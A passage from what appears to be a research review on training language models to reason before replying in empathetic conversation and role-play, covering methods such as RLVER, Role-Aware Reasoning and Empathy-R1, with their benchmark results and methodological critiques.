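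This is the closest test of the training-mismatch explanation on everyday conversation with human raters. But the win rates of the two best models differ by only five votes in 200, which could easily be chance. The clearer gain is in log-probability, and a model can get better at predicting what people say without becoming more tactful. In one example, someone's cat has run away, and the thinking model replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." The researchers consider this reply empathetic, but someone whose cat is missing might find it insensitive.

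### Rewards from simulated feelings

A reply to a friend can also be judged by how the friend feels afterwards. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built a reward from this idea, using another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play the friend. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The training loop works like this:

1. The simulated user opens with a problem.
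2. The model being trained replies, either directly or after a trace.
3. The simulator works out how the reply would make the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message.
4. The conversation continues for up to ten turns, but ends early if the goal is met or the score falls to zero.
5. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

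The reward therefore covers something that single-reply ratings miss, since a reply that pleases at first may lead the conversation nowhere. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the models on emotional support and on more general chit-chat, with simulated users again supplying the scores:

| | Support, no thinking | Support, thinking | Chit-chat, no thinking | Chit-chat, thinking |
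|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 | 53.4 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 | 49.2 | 53.0 |

The untrained model scored 13.3 on support and 37.8 on chit-chat. Thinking models scored higher than non-thinking models under both algorithms and on both kinds of conversation. The large gap under PPO may be partly due to a training failure, because the non-thinking model's scores collapsed during training. The gap of about four points under GRPO is probably a better estimate of the effect of thinking, because both models trained more steadily.

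The two conditions didn't use the same prompt. The thinking prompt told the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies and the style of its reply. The non-thinking prompt left this out but advised the model to be brief and use everyday words and interjections. If the simulated users responded better to longer and more searching replies, this advice would have put the non-thinking models at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same advice on style.

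It is also unclear whether the scores reflect real feelings. They correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with separate ratings of empathy, which is encouraging. But Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator in both training and testing, so the models may have learned what suits DeepSeek-V3. A score that correlates well with empathy in ordinary models can also stop doing so in models trained to maximise it.

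Training with simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please lowered both models' scores on the original support test. The thinking model's score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, while the non-thinking model's fell from 61.7 to 19.8. This may be because a model gets little useful feedback from users who reject most of what it tries. Thinking may have helped the thinking model find the occasional reply that worked.

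Despite the casual setting, these conversations are mostly about support. The model's task is to make a friend feel better. Unlike people in SI-Bench, the friend doesn't test the model's interest or act distant to gain an advantage.

### Prescribing better reasoning

Researchers can also decide what good reasoning looks like and train a model to produce it, rather than letting a reward shape the traces. Tang and colleagues did this with Role-Aware Reasoning, a method meant to reduce attention diversion and style drift in role-play. To keep the model's attention on its role, they had a larger reasoning model write traces while reminding it of the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation. They then trained a Llama-3 8B model on these traces and the replies that followed them.

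Against style drift, they divided scenes into logical ones and vivid ones, and had the larger model reason about each in two styles, one focused on facts and one on the character's own knowledge. Factual reasoning about a logical scene was a good example and factual reasoning about a vivid scene a bad one, with the reverse for character-based reasoning. The smaller model learned to prefer the good examples by minimising

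−log σ[p(y⁺|x) − p(y⁻|x)]

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the good and bad outputs, including their traces, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody rated the replies for this step. The researchers assumed that a suitable style of reasoning would lead to a suitable reply.

These are some of the CharacterBench scores, with the plain distilled model for comparison:

| | Empathetic responsiveness | Human-likeness | Engagement | Average of all 13 |
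|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, thinking off | 2.93 | 2.61 | 2.83 | 3.49 |
| Distilled model, thinking on | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.84 | 3.57 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.93 | 3.69 |
| Without the style training | 2.89 | 2.76 | 3.01 | 3.60 |
| Without the role reminders | 2.63 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 3.49 |

The full method has the best average, but it recovers only half of the empathy that the distilled model lost by thinking. The style training hardly changed human-likeness and slightly lowered empathy and engagement, though it should have made replies warmer and more natural if style drift was the problem. It mainly improved factual accuracy and consistency of behaviour. The role reminders seem more useful, but the model without them was also not trained on the larger model's traces, so its low scores may have another cause.

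*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prescribes an analysis much like SI-Bench's for replies to long posts about mental health. The model works through the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from a reply, and a strategy for responding. It is first trained to imitate 200 examples. It then gets one reward for using the format and another if an embedding model trained on counsellors' replies rates the reply as close enough to the question.

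Imitation alone lowered a combined score for word overlap and variety from 0.246 to 0.232. Reward training after imitation raised it to 0.262. A version without the four-part analysis reached 0.251, so the analysis seems to have helped a little after reward training. But these are automatic measures with the same weaknesses as BLEU-2, and the version without the analysis scored higher on the one that rewards long shared sequences of words.

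Twenty people also ranked replies from six models to a sample of 100 posts, without knowing which model wrote each reply. On posts from the researchers' own dataset, they ranked *Empathy-R1*'s reply first in 44.3% of cases. The untrained Qwen3-8B came first in 16.3% with its built-in thinking off and 11.4% with it on. This is good evidence that the full training works, but the six models didn't include the version trained without the analysis, so the lead could come entirely from training on counselling replies.

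### Newer methods and their human ratings

Several newer methods combine reasoning about a character or user with rewards. In *MemRole* (2026), 20 evaluators rated role-play replies from six models, and the method's 32-billion-parameter model won 72.3% of its pairwise comparisons. In *Character-R1* (2026), four graduate students judged 100 conversations, and a model won only if it was better in both knowledge and style. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from *RLVER* with those from two later methods. These tests show which complete system people prefer, but none compares the same model trained with and without a reasoning trace.

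The automatic tests give more direct evidence. *MemRole*'s smaller model scored 5.2 points lower on dialogue when the researchers removed the planning of a response strategy from its reasoning. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) tested thinking at different stages of training. Thinking did not improve the results of a model that had only imitated examples, but it brought consistent gains after reward training. The training-mismatch explanation predicts this pattern, but these scores measure the character's images rather than its conversation.

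Researchers still disagree about whether to grade the trace. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) grades it with a rubric that checks, for example, whether the analysis leads logically to decisions and planned actions. Given what happened when Bhaskar and colleagues rewarded traces, researchers would need to show that such a rubric improves replies and not just analyses. A specialised rubric may well do better than a reward model that was not trained on traces.

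### What training implies for the other explanations

The training-mismatch explanation is compatible with most of the others because it can account for the problems they describe. A model that has never had feedback on replies written after a plan has had no chance to learn how loosely to follow one, which could be why it applies plans too literally. Rewarding only the reply would correct this, since a blunt change of subject would receive little reward however well it matched the plan.

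Annotators liked the lines from Gandhi and colleagues' thinking model at least as much as those from the model that learned from human lines without thinking. This makes style drift look less like a necessary effect of reasoning, because the thinking model should have sounded less natural if formal analysis always made the next sentence formal. The role reminders modestly support attention diversion as an explanation. Loss of relational context remains almost untested, because none of these rewards comes from someone with a real relationship to protect.

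Inexperience could even explain why SI-Bench's human expert, a student, did worse when filling in a five-point form before every message, since the exercise was presumably new to them. With practice and feedback, the student might have learned to use the form or to pay it less attention. But inexperience explains some of the model results less well. If it were the cause, models with built-in reasoning would probably cope best with a prompted analysis, yet GPT-4o, which has none, had the highest CoT win rate. Perhaps the form was equally unfamiliar to every model, and experience with other kinds of reasoning didn't carry over.

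None of these studies repeats SI-Bench's blind human comparison after training. Bhaskar and colleagues' raters compared answers to general requests, and Gandhi and colleagues' annotators compared each model with a person rather than with its counterpart. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on human ratings of replies to real chat messages, one with a reasoning trace and one without, and then have new raters choose between their replies. If the raters still preferred the replies from the copy without a trace, lack of training could no longer be the main explanation.
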